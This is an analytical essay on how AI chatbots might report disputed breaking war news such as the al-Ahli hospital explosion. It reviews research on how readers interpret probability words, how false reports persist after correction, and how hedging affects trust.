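Waiting for the facts to settle can be a way of avoiding difficult judgments for fear of being wrong, which the US directive warns intelligence analysts against. Some facts also never settle, and a model that waited for agreement about al-Ahli would still be silent. A workable rule would have the model wait only until a definite point, such as the first independent check of the footage, and then report any remaining disagreement.

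The model must also recognize that an event is new. When researchers asked ChatGPT about Maduro two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) concludes that the fault lay in deciding when to search. A policy on breaking news would not have helped, because the model had no indication that there was any news. A simpler rule against denying recent events without searching first would have helped.

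### Withholding one judgment

Most of these problems come from refusing the whole question. A model can instead answer it and withhold judgment only on the point that is unsettled. Rather than saying "I can't discuss the explosion," it can say "There are reports of an explosion at the hospital, but no independent source has established the cause." The reader then learns what is known so far and what isn't.

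A model that withholds a conclusion should still name the disputed point. "The situation is complex and still developing" could describe any war, and the reader can't tell whether the doubt concerns the cause of an explosion, the death toll or whether the explosion happened at all. The model should also give its reason for withholding, because readers should react differently to "no investigator has reached the site" than to "company policy."

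The fourth view, like the second, keeps the model's own estimate out of the summary. It also leaves out accusations that nobody has checked, even when the model could attribute them properly.

### What assistants do now

In 2024 most chatbots declined most questions about news and politics, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Evidence from 2026 suggests that leading assistants now usually answer. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that in February the best of six commercial chatbots got more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories right. A ban on same-day news would have withheld those correct answers. But the questions were about details in published articles, such as figures and locations, and a model can find the right article without knowing whether a warring party told the reporter the truth.

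Results on false claims were less reassuring. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that eleven chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time in January. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* found that Grok often answered inaccurately when people on X asked it to verify footage during the war with Iran.

Models still show some caution, but it may not last through a conversation. In February, The Jerusalem Post asked four models to name the day of a possible US strike on Iran. Claude at first refused to give a date and later forecast a weekend. Refusing to predict a future event is easier to defend than refusing to describe one that witnesses have already filmed. Companies have since released newer models, so these tests are better evidence of the move away from refusal than of how any assistant behaves in December 2026.

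### Al-Ahli at three hours, saying little

At 9:50 p.m. Gaza time, a model that withheld the disputed points but did not refuse the question might have answered:

> News organizations are reporting a deadly explosion at al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City this evening. Officials in Gaza say many people have died, but their figures differ and there is no independent count. The cause has not been independently established, so I can't say who was responsible. The Associated Press and the New York Times are updating their coverage. Anyone near the hospital should follow instructions from local emergency services. This answer was written at 9:50 p.m. and may soon be out of date.

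This answer would have needed no correction, because it leaves out the toll of 500 and includes nothing that Israel's denial would have changed. But it is the least useful of the four to the aid agency deciding about its convoy, because the agency would not learn that a misfired rocket was possible or roughly how many people may have died.

Leaving out the accusation is a problem too. Many people asking that evening would already have seen the claim that Israel had bombed the hospital. They needed to know that it came from one ministry and that nobody had checked it, and a model that avoids the subject can't tell them.

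The referral to live coverage would not have kept readers away from unchecked claims either, because the *Times* homepage was still leading with the ministry's accusation.

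## Do readers take probability words as the writer meant them?

The first view recommends that a model pick its probability words from a fixed list. This helps readers only if they attach roughly the same numbers to those words as the model does. Kent's colleagues attached different numbers to "serious possibility", but that was an unusually bad phrase. Psychologists have since tested better words on thousands of people, and researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models.

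### How far people agree

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990), which collected the average numerical meanings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, mostly of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly, even though the studies differed in instructions, question formats and contexts. The main exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people.

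They also found that words like "very" roughly halve a probability word's distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%.

But individual readers can disagree about a word even when averages agree. *Tidy Tuesday* (2026) tabulates answers from 5,174 people, who put "likely" at 72.6% on average and "unlikely" at 19%. Almost everyone put "about even" at 50%. "Realistic possibility" averaged 57%, and the answers were about twice as spread out as those for "likely".

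Given those figures, the average reader can misread terms that analysts use correctly under the official scales. British analysts use "realistic possibility" for probabilities just below 50%, so the average reader thinks the event will probably happen when the analyst thinks it probably won't. With "unlikely", the reader's estimate can be too low. An American analyst who gives a ceasefire a 40% chance can correctly call it "unlikely", but the average reader will think of something nearer 20%.

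In a smaller survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half of respondents put "likely" between 65% and 75%. About 86% of answers ended in 0 or 5, which suggests that people think of probability in fairly coarse steps.

### One word, many numbers

A probability word is vague even to one person, and asking for a single number hides that. In the 1980s Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and colleagues developed a way to measure this vagueness, called a *membership function*. A person rates how well each probability fits a word, from 0 ("not at all") to 1 ("absolutely"). For "likely", someone might give 40% a rating of 0, 60% a rating of 0.5, 75% a rating of 1 and 95% a rating of 0.3. Plotted as a curve, the ratings peak at the best single translation of the word, and the curve's width shows how vague the word is to that person.

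Researchers can also use these curves to build a scale that follows ordinary usage. The boundary between "likely" and "very likely" goes where their curves cross, because "very likely" becomes the better fit above that point. Ho, Budescu and colleagues built such a scale from the ratings of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British ones (*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, 2015). It matched the British analysts' understanding better than the official American or British scales did.

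So the official meanings don't come naturally even to people in the profession, although 61 analysts is a small sample. But *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that David Mandel, one of Ho's co-authors, found quite good agreement in other work between what a Canadian intelligence unit meant by its terms and how readers understood them.

Readers also adjust a probability word to fit what they already believe about the event. Wallsten and two colleagues found in 1986 that base rates affect how people interpret such words. Suppose a summary calls an Israeli strike the "likely" cause of an explosion in Gaza. A reader who thinks Israeli munitions cause nearly all such explosions may take this to mean a 90% chance, while one who has just read about misfired rockets may take it to mean 60%. If the model already included the base rate in its estimate, the first reader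 has counted it twice.

### The climate-panel experiments

The best-known experiments use sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Like the intelligence agencies, the IPCC publishes a table that defines its probability words numerically.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 of the panel's sentences containing probability words. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the panel had intended. One group saw only the words, and another could also look up the panel's table of their meanings at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each word. One of these groups saw the panel's own range, and the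 other saw a narrower range within it.

| Term | Panel's definition | Median reading, words only or with a table | Median reading, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence didn't include numbers, volunteers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the panel had defined them, especially the stronger terms. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Overall, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the panel's definitions, and putting numbers in the sentence reduced this to 41%.

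The table probably exaggerates the problem with "unlikely" and "very unlikely". To get enough sentences with these words, the researchers reversed some of the panel's statements, which produced double negatives such as "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Anyone who lost track of the negatives would have given far too high a number.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found the same pull toward 50% in all 25 of its samples, which covered 24 countries and 17 languages. The survey had almost 11,000 valid responses, according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). Mother Jones reported in *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) that people took "very likely" to mean 62% on average.

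In that study too, adding numbers helped less than one might expect. Only 27% of readers understood the panel's meaning when they had the words and a separate table, and 40% did when the numbers were in the sentence. Budescu told SciDev.Net that readers who misreported the printed numbers may have let their own opinion of how likely the event was influence their answers.

If so, probabilities should be at least as hard to convey about wars as about climate change, because many readers already have a view about who is guilty. A supporter of one side who sees "likely (55–80%)" may understand the word but disagree with the estimate, and so report a different one.

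### Severe outcomes and negative wording

Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag reported in 2003 that writers and readers interpret probability words differently, depending in part on how severe the event is. They suspected this would lead the public to underestimate the climate panel's probabilities.

One possible reason is that people ordinarily choose stronger words for worse outcomes. They might call a 10% chance of drizzle "unlikely" but a 10% chance that a bridge will come under fire "a real danger". Readers who expect this exaggeration will assume a lower probability than the word suggests, which makes their estimate too low if the writer was following a fixed scale. Other readers may estimate too high, because a frightening outcome is easy to imagine and therefore feels more probable. When a model summarizes a war, nearly every outcome it describes is severe, so readers may not take "likely"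 to mean what it does in a weather forecast.

Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* that negative probability words generally convey values further from 50% than their positive counterparts. The *Tidy Tuesday* averages show the same pattern. If "likely" means 73% and "unlikely" means 19%, then "a rocket is the likely cause" gives the rocket 73%, while "it is unlikely that anything but a rocket was the cause" gives it 81%.

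People also agree less about what negative terms mean. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of readers' best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", but only 13 for "likely" and "very likely". A positive phrase makes readers think of reasons the event would happen, while a negative one draws attention to the event not happening without specifying what would happen instead. People may also have less practice with negative terms, since they notice events more than non-events.

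This difference in attention can change decisions even when the probability stays the same. Wintle and colleagues describe a study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was described as "quite uncertain", although another group had given the two phrases the same probability. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse.

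If the chance that a road is safe is 40%, a model could write either "there is some chance that the road is safe" or "it is not certain that the road is safe." To the aid agency deciding about its convoy, the first sounds like encouragement to go and the second like a warning to stay. If the summary isn't meant as advice, it is safer to give the number.

### Do models use the words as people do?

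Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, gave GPT-2, an early language model, pairs of sentences in which only one used a suitable probability word. It chose correctly about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve, while people got around 90% or more right.

By 2024 the larger models did much better. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and ERNIE-4, from the Chinese company Baidu. They put 17 expressions into short sentences such as "They will probably launch before us", then asked each model how probable the event was. They compared the models' answers with those of the 123 people in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey.

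GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the 17 expressions, and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's estimates agreed with people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but its median differed from theirs by 15 points for "likely" and 10 points for "probable" and "unlikely", which are among the words most needed in summaries of disputed events. The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because the question was about how likely the event was rather than what the speaker meant. A model's own estimate for launches could have affected its answers, just as Budescu suspected that his human readers' views affected theirs.

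Tang and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether GPT-4 could choose a word to fit the evidence. They gave it twenty measurements, such as heights, and asked whether the next one was "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" below some value. It did better than chance, but it scored nearly perfectly on one measure only because it kept choosing the same word as the probability changed. A model that did this when summarizing a war would keep writing "likely" as the evidence for a claim strengthened or weakened.

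*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) reports a larger comparison of 19 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5, and small models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Each model gave a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 probability expressions, shown without a surrounding sentence, and repeated this ten times. The human benchmark was Mosteller and Youtz's collection of averages.

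The models' estimates were generally close to the human averages and ranked the words in the same order. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. But hardly anyone may mean 37%, because that figure averages one group that takes "possible" to mean close to zero and another that takes it to mean about 50%. A model that uses "possible" in Kent's sense, for something whose odds nobody can estimate, should therefore say that it can't give a probability.

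Models also gave most of the other words higher numbers than people did. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' averages add up to about 96. The gap between models and people seemed somewhat larger for negative words, but the evidence for that was weak. A model may therefore write "a wider war is unlikely" when its estimate is higher than the probability readers infer, which would falsely reassure them.

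The benchmark has its own weaknesses. Students and medical workers supplied much of its data, and it dates from 1990, so some of the gap may come from changes in how people use the words.

### From number to word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used probability words consistently. They gave the model a number, such as 72, and asked for a word or short phrase that described the probability. In a separate query, they gave it that word or phrase and asked for a number. If the model described 72 as "likely" and then turned "likely" into 75, the error was 3 points. They ran this test 150 times for each model.

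Some error is unavoidable because there are fewer probability words than numbers. A model that divides the scale into *k* equal bands and always returns the middle of the right band will be off by 25/*k* points on average, or about 3.6 points with the seven words in the US directive. A model that always answers 50 will be off by 25 points on average.

GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, by 15. Four small models did worse than if they had always answered 50. This matters in practice because developers sometimes use small models for summaries to save money and time. Companies have since released newer models, and the larger ones in this test were already consistent enough that their remaining error matters less than the differences between readers.

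A low error also doesn't show that readers will understand the model. The model could use "unlikely" for 35% every time and convert the word back to 35% every time, while readers take it to mean 20%.

Asking models to explain their answers usually made each model more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models. It also confused a few models. When asked about the word "impossible", GPT-5.4 nano once reversed the scale in its explanation and answered 90%.

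Catarina Belem and colleagues, whose work Petridis and colleagues describe, found that models assign the same expression a higher probability when they rate the statement it is attached to as true. People do this too, but much less. Suppose two governments each call their own account of an explosion "likely". A model that rates one account as more plausible may report that government as surer than the other, although both used the same word. The model should therefore quote the original word and give any numerical estimate of its own separately.

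### Do the words survive translation?

People follow wars in many languages, and a model often retrieves pages in one language and answers in another. Translation seems to have only a modest effect on how people interpret probability words. The studies that Mosteller and Youtz reviewed found only mild effects, and Budescu and colleagues found that readers in all 17 of the languages they studied took the words to mean something closer to 50% than intended. Interpretations did become more alike across languages when numbers appeared beside the words, so the words alone had not conveyed exactly the same meaning in every language.

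Models can have more trouble with some expressions than others. When Tang and colleagues translated their sentences into Chinese, most answers changed little, but GPT-4's median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points. For "we doubt", the median moved by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. The larger shift for "we doubt" may be because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect". An official who doubts that a rocket hit the hospital and one who suspects that it did make nearly opposite claims.

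Even a correct translation can leave the probability unclear. French military intelligence called a Palestinian rocket the "most probable hypothesis" for the explosion at al-Ahli hospital, which ranks that explanation above the others without giving its probability. If three explanations had chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, the first would be the most probable but would still have a 60% chance of being wrong. A model should therefore not shorten the phrase to "France says a rocket was probably responsible".

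### How sure the whole answer sounds

Readers judge a model's confidence by how fluent, detailed and long its answer is, as well as by its probability words. Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared how accurate models were with how accurate people thought they were. As Petridis and colleagues summarize the results, people systematically overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident whether or not the answers were any better.

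This is compatible with the climate experiments, in which readers took strong words to be weaker than the panel intended. Those readers were interpreting a term in a single sentence, while Steyvers' participants were deciding whether to believe an answer. Someone can take "likely" to mean only 60% and still finish four fluent paragraphs convinced that the model's account is correct.

A chatbot might say an Israeli strike was "likely" and add the hospital's history, the ranges of several rockets and a timeline of the bombing. These details may all be true, but any that don't bear on the cause only make the answer longer. A model can limit this effect by separating background from the evidence for its judgment, or by leaving the background out.

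The first view has a particular problem here because the model would have to explain its confidence rating, which adds length. Explaining why the evidence is poor should affect readers differently from arguing for the answer. Still, one short sentence, such as "only one party has given an account", is probably safer than a paragraph about methods.

A model's words may also express more confidence than is justified. Steyvers and Megan Peters reviewed research comparing the confidence in a model's token probabilities with the confidence it expresses in words. The confidence expressed in words was less reliable and more often too high. So a reader can understand "very likely" as the model's developers intended and still be overconfident, because the model should have written "likely".

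### Numbers beside the words

Defenders of fixed probability words can reasonably answer most of the evidence about readers by proposing that writers print the numerical range next to the word every time. Wintle and colleagues tested this with the US intelligence scale. They asked 924 members of the public, over half of them Australian, to read eight statements from real US intelligence reports, including one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. The readers gave the range and best estimate they thought the writers intended.

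The researchers measured how well each reader's range matched the official one by dividing the width the two ranges shared by the total width they covered. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the directive defines it as 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover, an overlap of 53%.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
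|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Words with the range in a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Brackets doubled the overlap. The link and the pop-up had little effect, mainly because about half of the people who had them never used them. So if a chatbot explains its scale on a help page or behind an icon, most readers will probably miss the explanation.

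These results are much better than those for the climate panel, probably in part because of the scale. The panel's definitions overlap, since "likely" means anything over 66% and "very likely" anything over 90%. The US bands meet at their edges without overlapping. Adam Harris and colleagues also found that people misread a term less when they saw both ends of its range, such as "66–100%", instead of "over 66%".

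From 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes had his Canadian intelligence unit put numbers beside its probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". His staff resisted at first because they thought numbers would make their judgments look like scientific measurements. Barnes reported that they got used to the practice and that it drew more attention to their judgments.

If the numbers convey most of the meaning, a model may not need the words at all. In *Words or numbers?*, Dhami and Mandel (2021) argue for using numerical ranges instead. This would keep readers from misinterpreting words such as "unlikely" and remove the advice those words imply, though some readers find percentages harder to use. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, people who were better with numbers came closer to the words' official meanings.

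Even when the sentence gave a range in brackets, nearly a fifth of readers' best estimates fell outside it. Some of these readers may have disagreed with the estimate, and more might disagree when the subject is a war. Wintle and colleagues found no link between readers' best estimates and whether they called themselves liberal or conservative, but they did not ask about foreign policy or which side readers supported.

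The range is also ambiguous. In "likely (55–80%)", the numbers define the word, but a reader may reasonably think they show how uncertain the model is about this particular event. In Budescu, Broomell and Por's experiment, people who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves, so readers do treat the width as information. The 45–55% in the first view's sample answer about al-Ahli is therefore especially misleading.

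Budescu and his co-authors proposed that writers could narrow a range when the evidence allowed it, such as "likely (65–75%)". This would help with well-studied events, but in the first hours of a conflict the model usually needs a wider range. For al-Ahli, an honest range might have been 20–80%, which covers three of the directive's seven bands. No word on the directive's list has that meaning, so the model would have to give the range without a probability word and explain that the evidence did not allow a narrower one.

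Finally, the description of the event may be vague. Budescu, Broomell and Por advise writers to define an event as precisely as they can before giving it a probability. "Israel was probably responsible" could mean that an Israeli munition hit the hospital, or that an Israeli interceptor knocked a Palestinian rocket off course. Two readers could agree that "probably" means 70% and still disagree about which event has that probability.

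## Does stating doubt protect readers from false early reports?

A reader can understand "unconfirmed" as the writer meant it and still believe the claim. How often this happens matters to all four views. The first and third rely on readers to adjust their beliefs to match a probability, and the second relies on them to treat a claim as tentative when they know nobody has checked it. The fourth leaves out unchecked accusations, which makes most sense if warnings don't work. Psychologists have tested parts of these assumptions, but mostly with invented stories, headlines, statistics and quiz questions rather than reports of wars.

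### The warehouse fire

People often keep using information in their reasoning after a retraction. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*, and the standard test for it uses a warehouse-fire story that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, describe the design and repeat it online.

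Readers see 15 short messages about the fire. The sixth implies that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders caused it. The thirteenth says that there was no paint or gas in the building, and for some readers the fourteenth adds that the fire was arson. A comparison group gets no correction. Everyone then answers questions such as "What was a possible cause of the fumes?", and the researchers count how often readers blame the paint or gas. They also check whether readers remember the correction.

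In most experiments of this kind, readers who saw the correction blame the paint and gas less often than readers who didn't, but more often than people who never read about paint or gas. Forgetting doesn't explain this. Lewandowsky, Stritzke and colleagues, in *Memory for Fact, Fiction, and Misinformation* (2005), describe another of Johnson and Seifert's stories, about a jewellery theft. Almost everyone remembered the suspect's alibi, yet people kept inferring that the suspect was guilty. They stopped when the story ended with someone else's arrest.

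The usual explanation is that a bare correction leaves readers without a cause. If they learn only that paint and gas didn't cause the fire, they keep using them to answer questions because they have no other explanation. Being told that the cause was arson gives them a replacement. In an early experiment, Johnson and Seifert found that people kept using a discredited detail when it explained the event, but not when the story mentioned the same detail only in passing.

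In Connor Desai and Reimers' online version, both kinds of correction worked, but offering arson as an alternative explanation was not clearly better than the correction alone. With only 21 and 25 people in the two groups, the result slightly favours no difference without ruling out a real benefit.

If the explanation is right, the early reports about al-Ahli were hard to correct, because newsrooms could say that an Israeli strike was not an established fact but had no confirmed cause to offer instead. This is a reason for a model to mention the main rival explanation on the first evening, as the sample answers for the first and third views do, so that readers never have just one cause in mind. That this would help is only a guess, because readers of the fire story get the alternative after the correction, when they have already accepted the first explanation.

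### How much survives a correction

On average, false information has less influence after a correction than the fire story might suggest. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. It found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of false information, but the remaining correlation was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

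Wars have many of the features that made corrections less effective in the analysis. Corrections were less effective when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when the correction came late. They were more effective when they matched the audience's worldview or came from the source of the false claim. Warring parties rarely correct themselves, and an accusation can circulate for days before anyone checks it.

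*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), an earlier analysis of 65 estimates, also suggests that studies using invented stories overstate how well corrections work. The correlation between receiving a correction and believing the false claim less was 0.48 for claims that researchers had made up and 0.14 for real claims already in circulation. For political claims it was 0.15.

Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science did not work on average. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected that this average pooled two different comparisons. People who saw a correction were compared both with people who saw only the false claim and with people who never saw the claim.

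In reply to a separate critique on the blog Data Colada, Chan and Albarracin defended combining the two comparisons, arguing that the first is more biased, but they also gave separate figures. Corrections reduced belief by 0.39 standard deviations, and 0.34 standard deviations of the false claim's influence remained. Because these effects are similar in size and count in opposite directions, averaging them gives a result near zero. The separate figures are more useful to chatbot designers because they show that correcting a false claim helps, but that avoiding spreading it is better.

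Continued influence is also less consistent when the false claim is about a person's character. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) describes some studies in which retracted allegations still affected impressions of people and others that found no such effect. One possible reason is that these experiments often list unrelated facts about someone, so the allegation doesn't connect them in the way that a claim about who fired a missile usually connects the events in a news story.

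### The Iraq war study

Lewandowsky and colleagues tested people's memory of news about the invasion of Iraq. Between mid-April and early May 2003, 872 people at universities in Australia, Germany and the United States filled in a questionnaire covering four true events, four events the researchers had invented, and four reports that the media had first presented as fact and later retracted. One retracted report was that Iraqi forces had executed allied prisoners. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, made that claim on 27 March, and defence officials substantially qualified it the next day.

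Participants rated how likely each event was to be true and, some pages later, said whether anyone had retracted the report. Among people who remembered a false report and knew about its retraction, the 50 Germans tended to think the report was false, while the 62 Americans tended to think it was true. The 29 Australians leaned towards false, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

The researchers attribute the difference to suspicion. They classed people as suspicious if they doubted that the war's purpose was to destroy weapons of mass destruction, and found that knowing about a retraction lowered belief in the retracted report mainly among these people. This fits laboratory work in which mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence once a judge hinted that someone might have introduced it to manipulate them.

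Politics could also explain some of the pattern. All four retracted reports suited the coalition, since they described a captured Iraqi general, executed prisoners, an uprising against the ruling party and the surrender of a whole division. Opponents of the war had a motive to disbelieve such stories whatever they knew about retractions. The respondents were also students and staff at a few universities, and people in the three countries had seen different coverage.

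The questionnaire also asked whether anyone had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. News reports of possible finds had usually called them tentative, and later reports had always disconfirmed them. Even so, 34% of the Americans, 17% of the Australians and 5% of the Germans wrongly remembered that someone had found such weapons. The hedges did not protect everyone, but no group in the study saw the same reports without them, so nobody can tell how many more people unhedged reports would have misled.

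The results suggest that models summarizing a war can help readers by mentioning a source's interest in a claim when the claim first appears. For example, "Gaza's health ministry, which is run by one of the warring parties, blames Israel" gives readers a reason to stop believing the accusation if it turns out to be false. This probably works best on readers who already distrust that party and so need the warning least.

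### Warnings and labels

In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) warned people in advance that they might be misled. A specific warning that explained the continued influence effect in detail reduced but did not eliminate people's reliance on a claim that the story later retracted. A general reminder that the media don't always check facts before publishing them helped less.

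That suggests standard disclaimers such as "details are still emerging" may offer limited protection, since they are closer to the general reminder. The specific warning was a short psychology lesson, which a chatbot could not put before every answer about a war. Neither warning was quite like the label "unverified", which marks one claim as doubtful without telling readers that they are prone to believe it anyway.

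Lewandowsky has suggested that a label might fail because people can automatically recall a familiar claim without the tag attached to it, so they may later believe a claim they once filed as false. By his account, the specific warning was as effective as an alternative explanation, perhaps because it made readers attach the tag more carefully. "Unverified" is also a tag, and a reader who remembers "Israeli strike" a week later may not remember that it was unverified.

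When readers see a label may also matter. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, people rated 36 headlines, half of them true, and saw a "true" or "false" tag just before, during or just after reading each one. A week later, with the tags gone, those who had seen the tags after reading were best at telling true headlines from false ones. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* found that early warnings and later corrections both reduced reliance on false information, though corrections usually reduced it more.

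A model can apply this within a single sentence by giving the claim first and then its status, as in "The ministry says an Israeli strike hit the hospital, but nobody independent has confirmed it." The evidence for that order is indirect, because the experiment's tags were final verdicts, which nobody can give on the first evening of a crisis.

Labels can still reduce belief in false headlines when people misremember the correction. In the second experiment in *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy*, some people recalled a false headline in place of the true one that corrected it, but they believed it less if it had originally carried a label. Labels made no significant difference to how much people believed the true headlines they recalled.

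The effect of attribution is harder to assess because it depends on the source. Since corrections work less well against claims from credible sources, "according to the health ministry" could make a claim harder to correct among readers who trust the ministry and less convincing to those who don't. This is acceptable under the second view, in which readers should use what they know about the source. But attribution does not replace saying that a claim is unchecked, which applies to both groups.

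*I Think This News Is Accurate* found that people shared less fake news and more real news when they had to endorse a headline's accuracy. Endorsing a headline makes the person who shares it responsible for the claim. A chatbot's warning can't do this, since users can copy the claim into a message without the warning.

### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Editors and officials often worry that readers will trust them less if they admit to uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They gave 1,122 people a short text containing one statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. For unemployment, a third saw only the figure of 1,484,000, a third also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and the rest read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure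 "could be somewhat higher or lower".

On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when no uncertainty was stated, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement. The difference between the first two could have been due to chance. Only the vague statement reduced trust in the report's writers, and it did so slightly. Across four experiments with 4,249 people in total, the vague statement reduced trust in the numbers by about 0.55 standard deviations and the range by about 0.15.

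The same held for a contested topic, migration from the European Union. People who disliked immigration trusted the statistic less to begin with, but a range or a vague statement affected them much as it affected everyone else.

The researchers then ran a test on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of a story about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. One version gave the rate as 3.9%, one as "an estimated 3.9%", and one added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made readers slightly more aware that the figure was uncertain and had no detectable effect on their trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. This is good evidence about ranges in real news, but the test did not include the vague statement that had reduced trust in the laboratory.

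Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement lowered trust in the people who produced the figure, by 0.12 points.

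Kerr and colleagues also tested British estimates of daily deaths, which are closer to a war's casualty figures. This time the range had no significant effect on trust, while the vague statement lowered trust in the number but not in its source. Neither study found that admitting uncertainty made people trust a number or its source more, but the loss of trust from a clear range is small.

Lower trust is sometimes appropriate, as when a reader trusts a death toll less after learning that nobody has checked it.

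Three details of the study by van der Bles and colleagues matter for summaries of wars. First, adding the word "estimated" did not make a number seem more uncertain to people, so "an estimated 500 dead" conveys almost no doubt. Second, doubling or halving the width of a range barely changed how uncertain the number seemed. Readers may therefore see little difference between 450 to 550 dead and 100 to 900 unless the model describes the second range as unusually wide. Third, the study's ranges came from statisticians using a known method, whereas "between 200 and 500" on the first evening at al-Ahli only reflected officials' differing figures. Van der Bles and colleagues left the effects of describing poor evidence to future research.

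### Hedged answers from a language model

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions to test the effect of doubt expressed by an AI system. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong, and all participants could look things up elsewhere. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was first-person in one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal in the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

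People who saw no hedges agreed with the AI 81% of the time and got 64% of the questions right. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 75% and accuracy rose to 73%. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. People who had no AI did about best, at 74%, largely because this AI was so often wrong.

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
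|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83% | 48% |

The last column shows that hedging helped people reject wrong answers, but they still did worse than people who had never seen the AI's answer.

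The evidence does not establish that a model should say "I'm not sure" rather than "it's not clear". Accuracy did not differ significantly between the people who saw each wording, and first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system again. When summarizing a war, a model should also choose wording that shows where the doubt lies. "I don't know who hit the hospital" suggests that someone else might know, while "nobody has established who hit the hospital" makes clear that asking another chatbot won't help.

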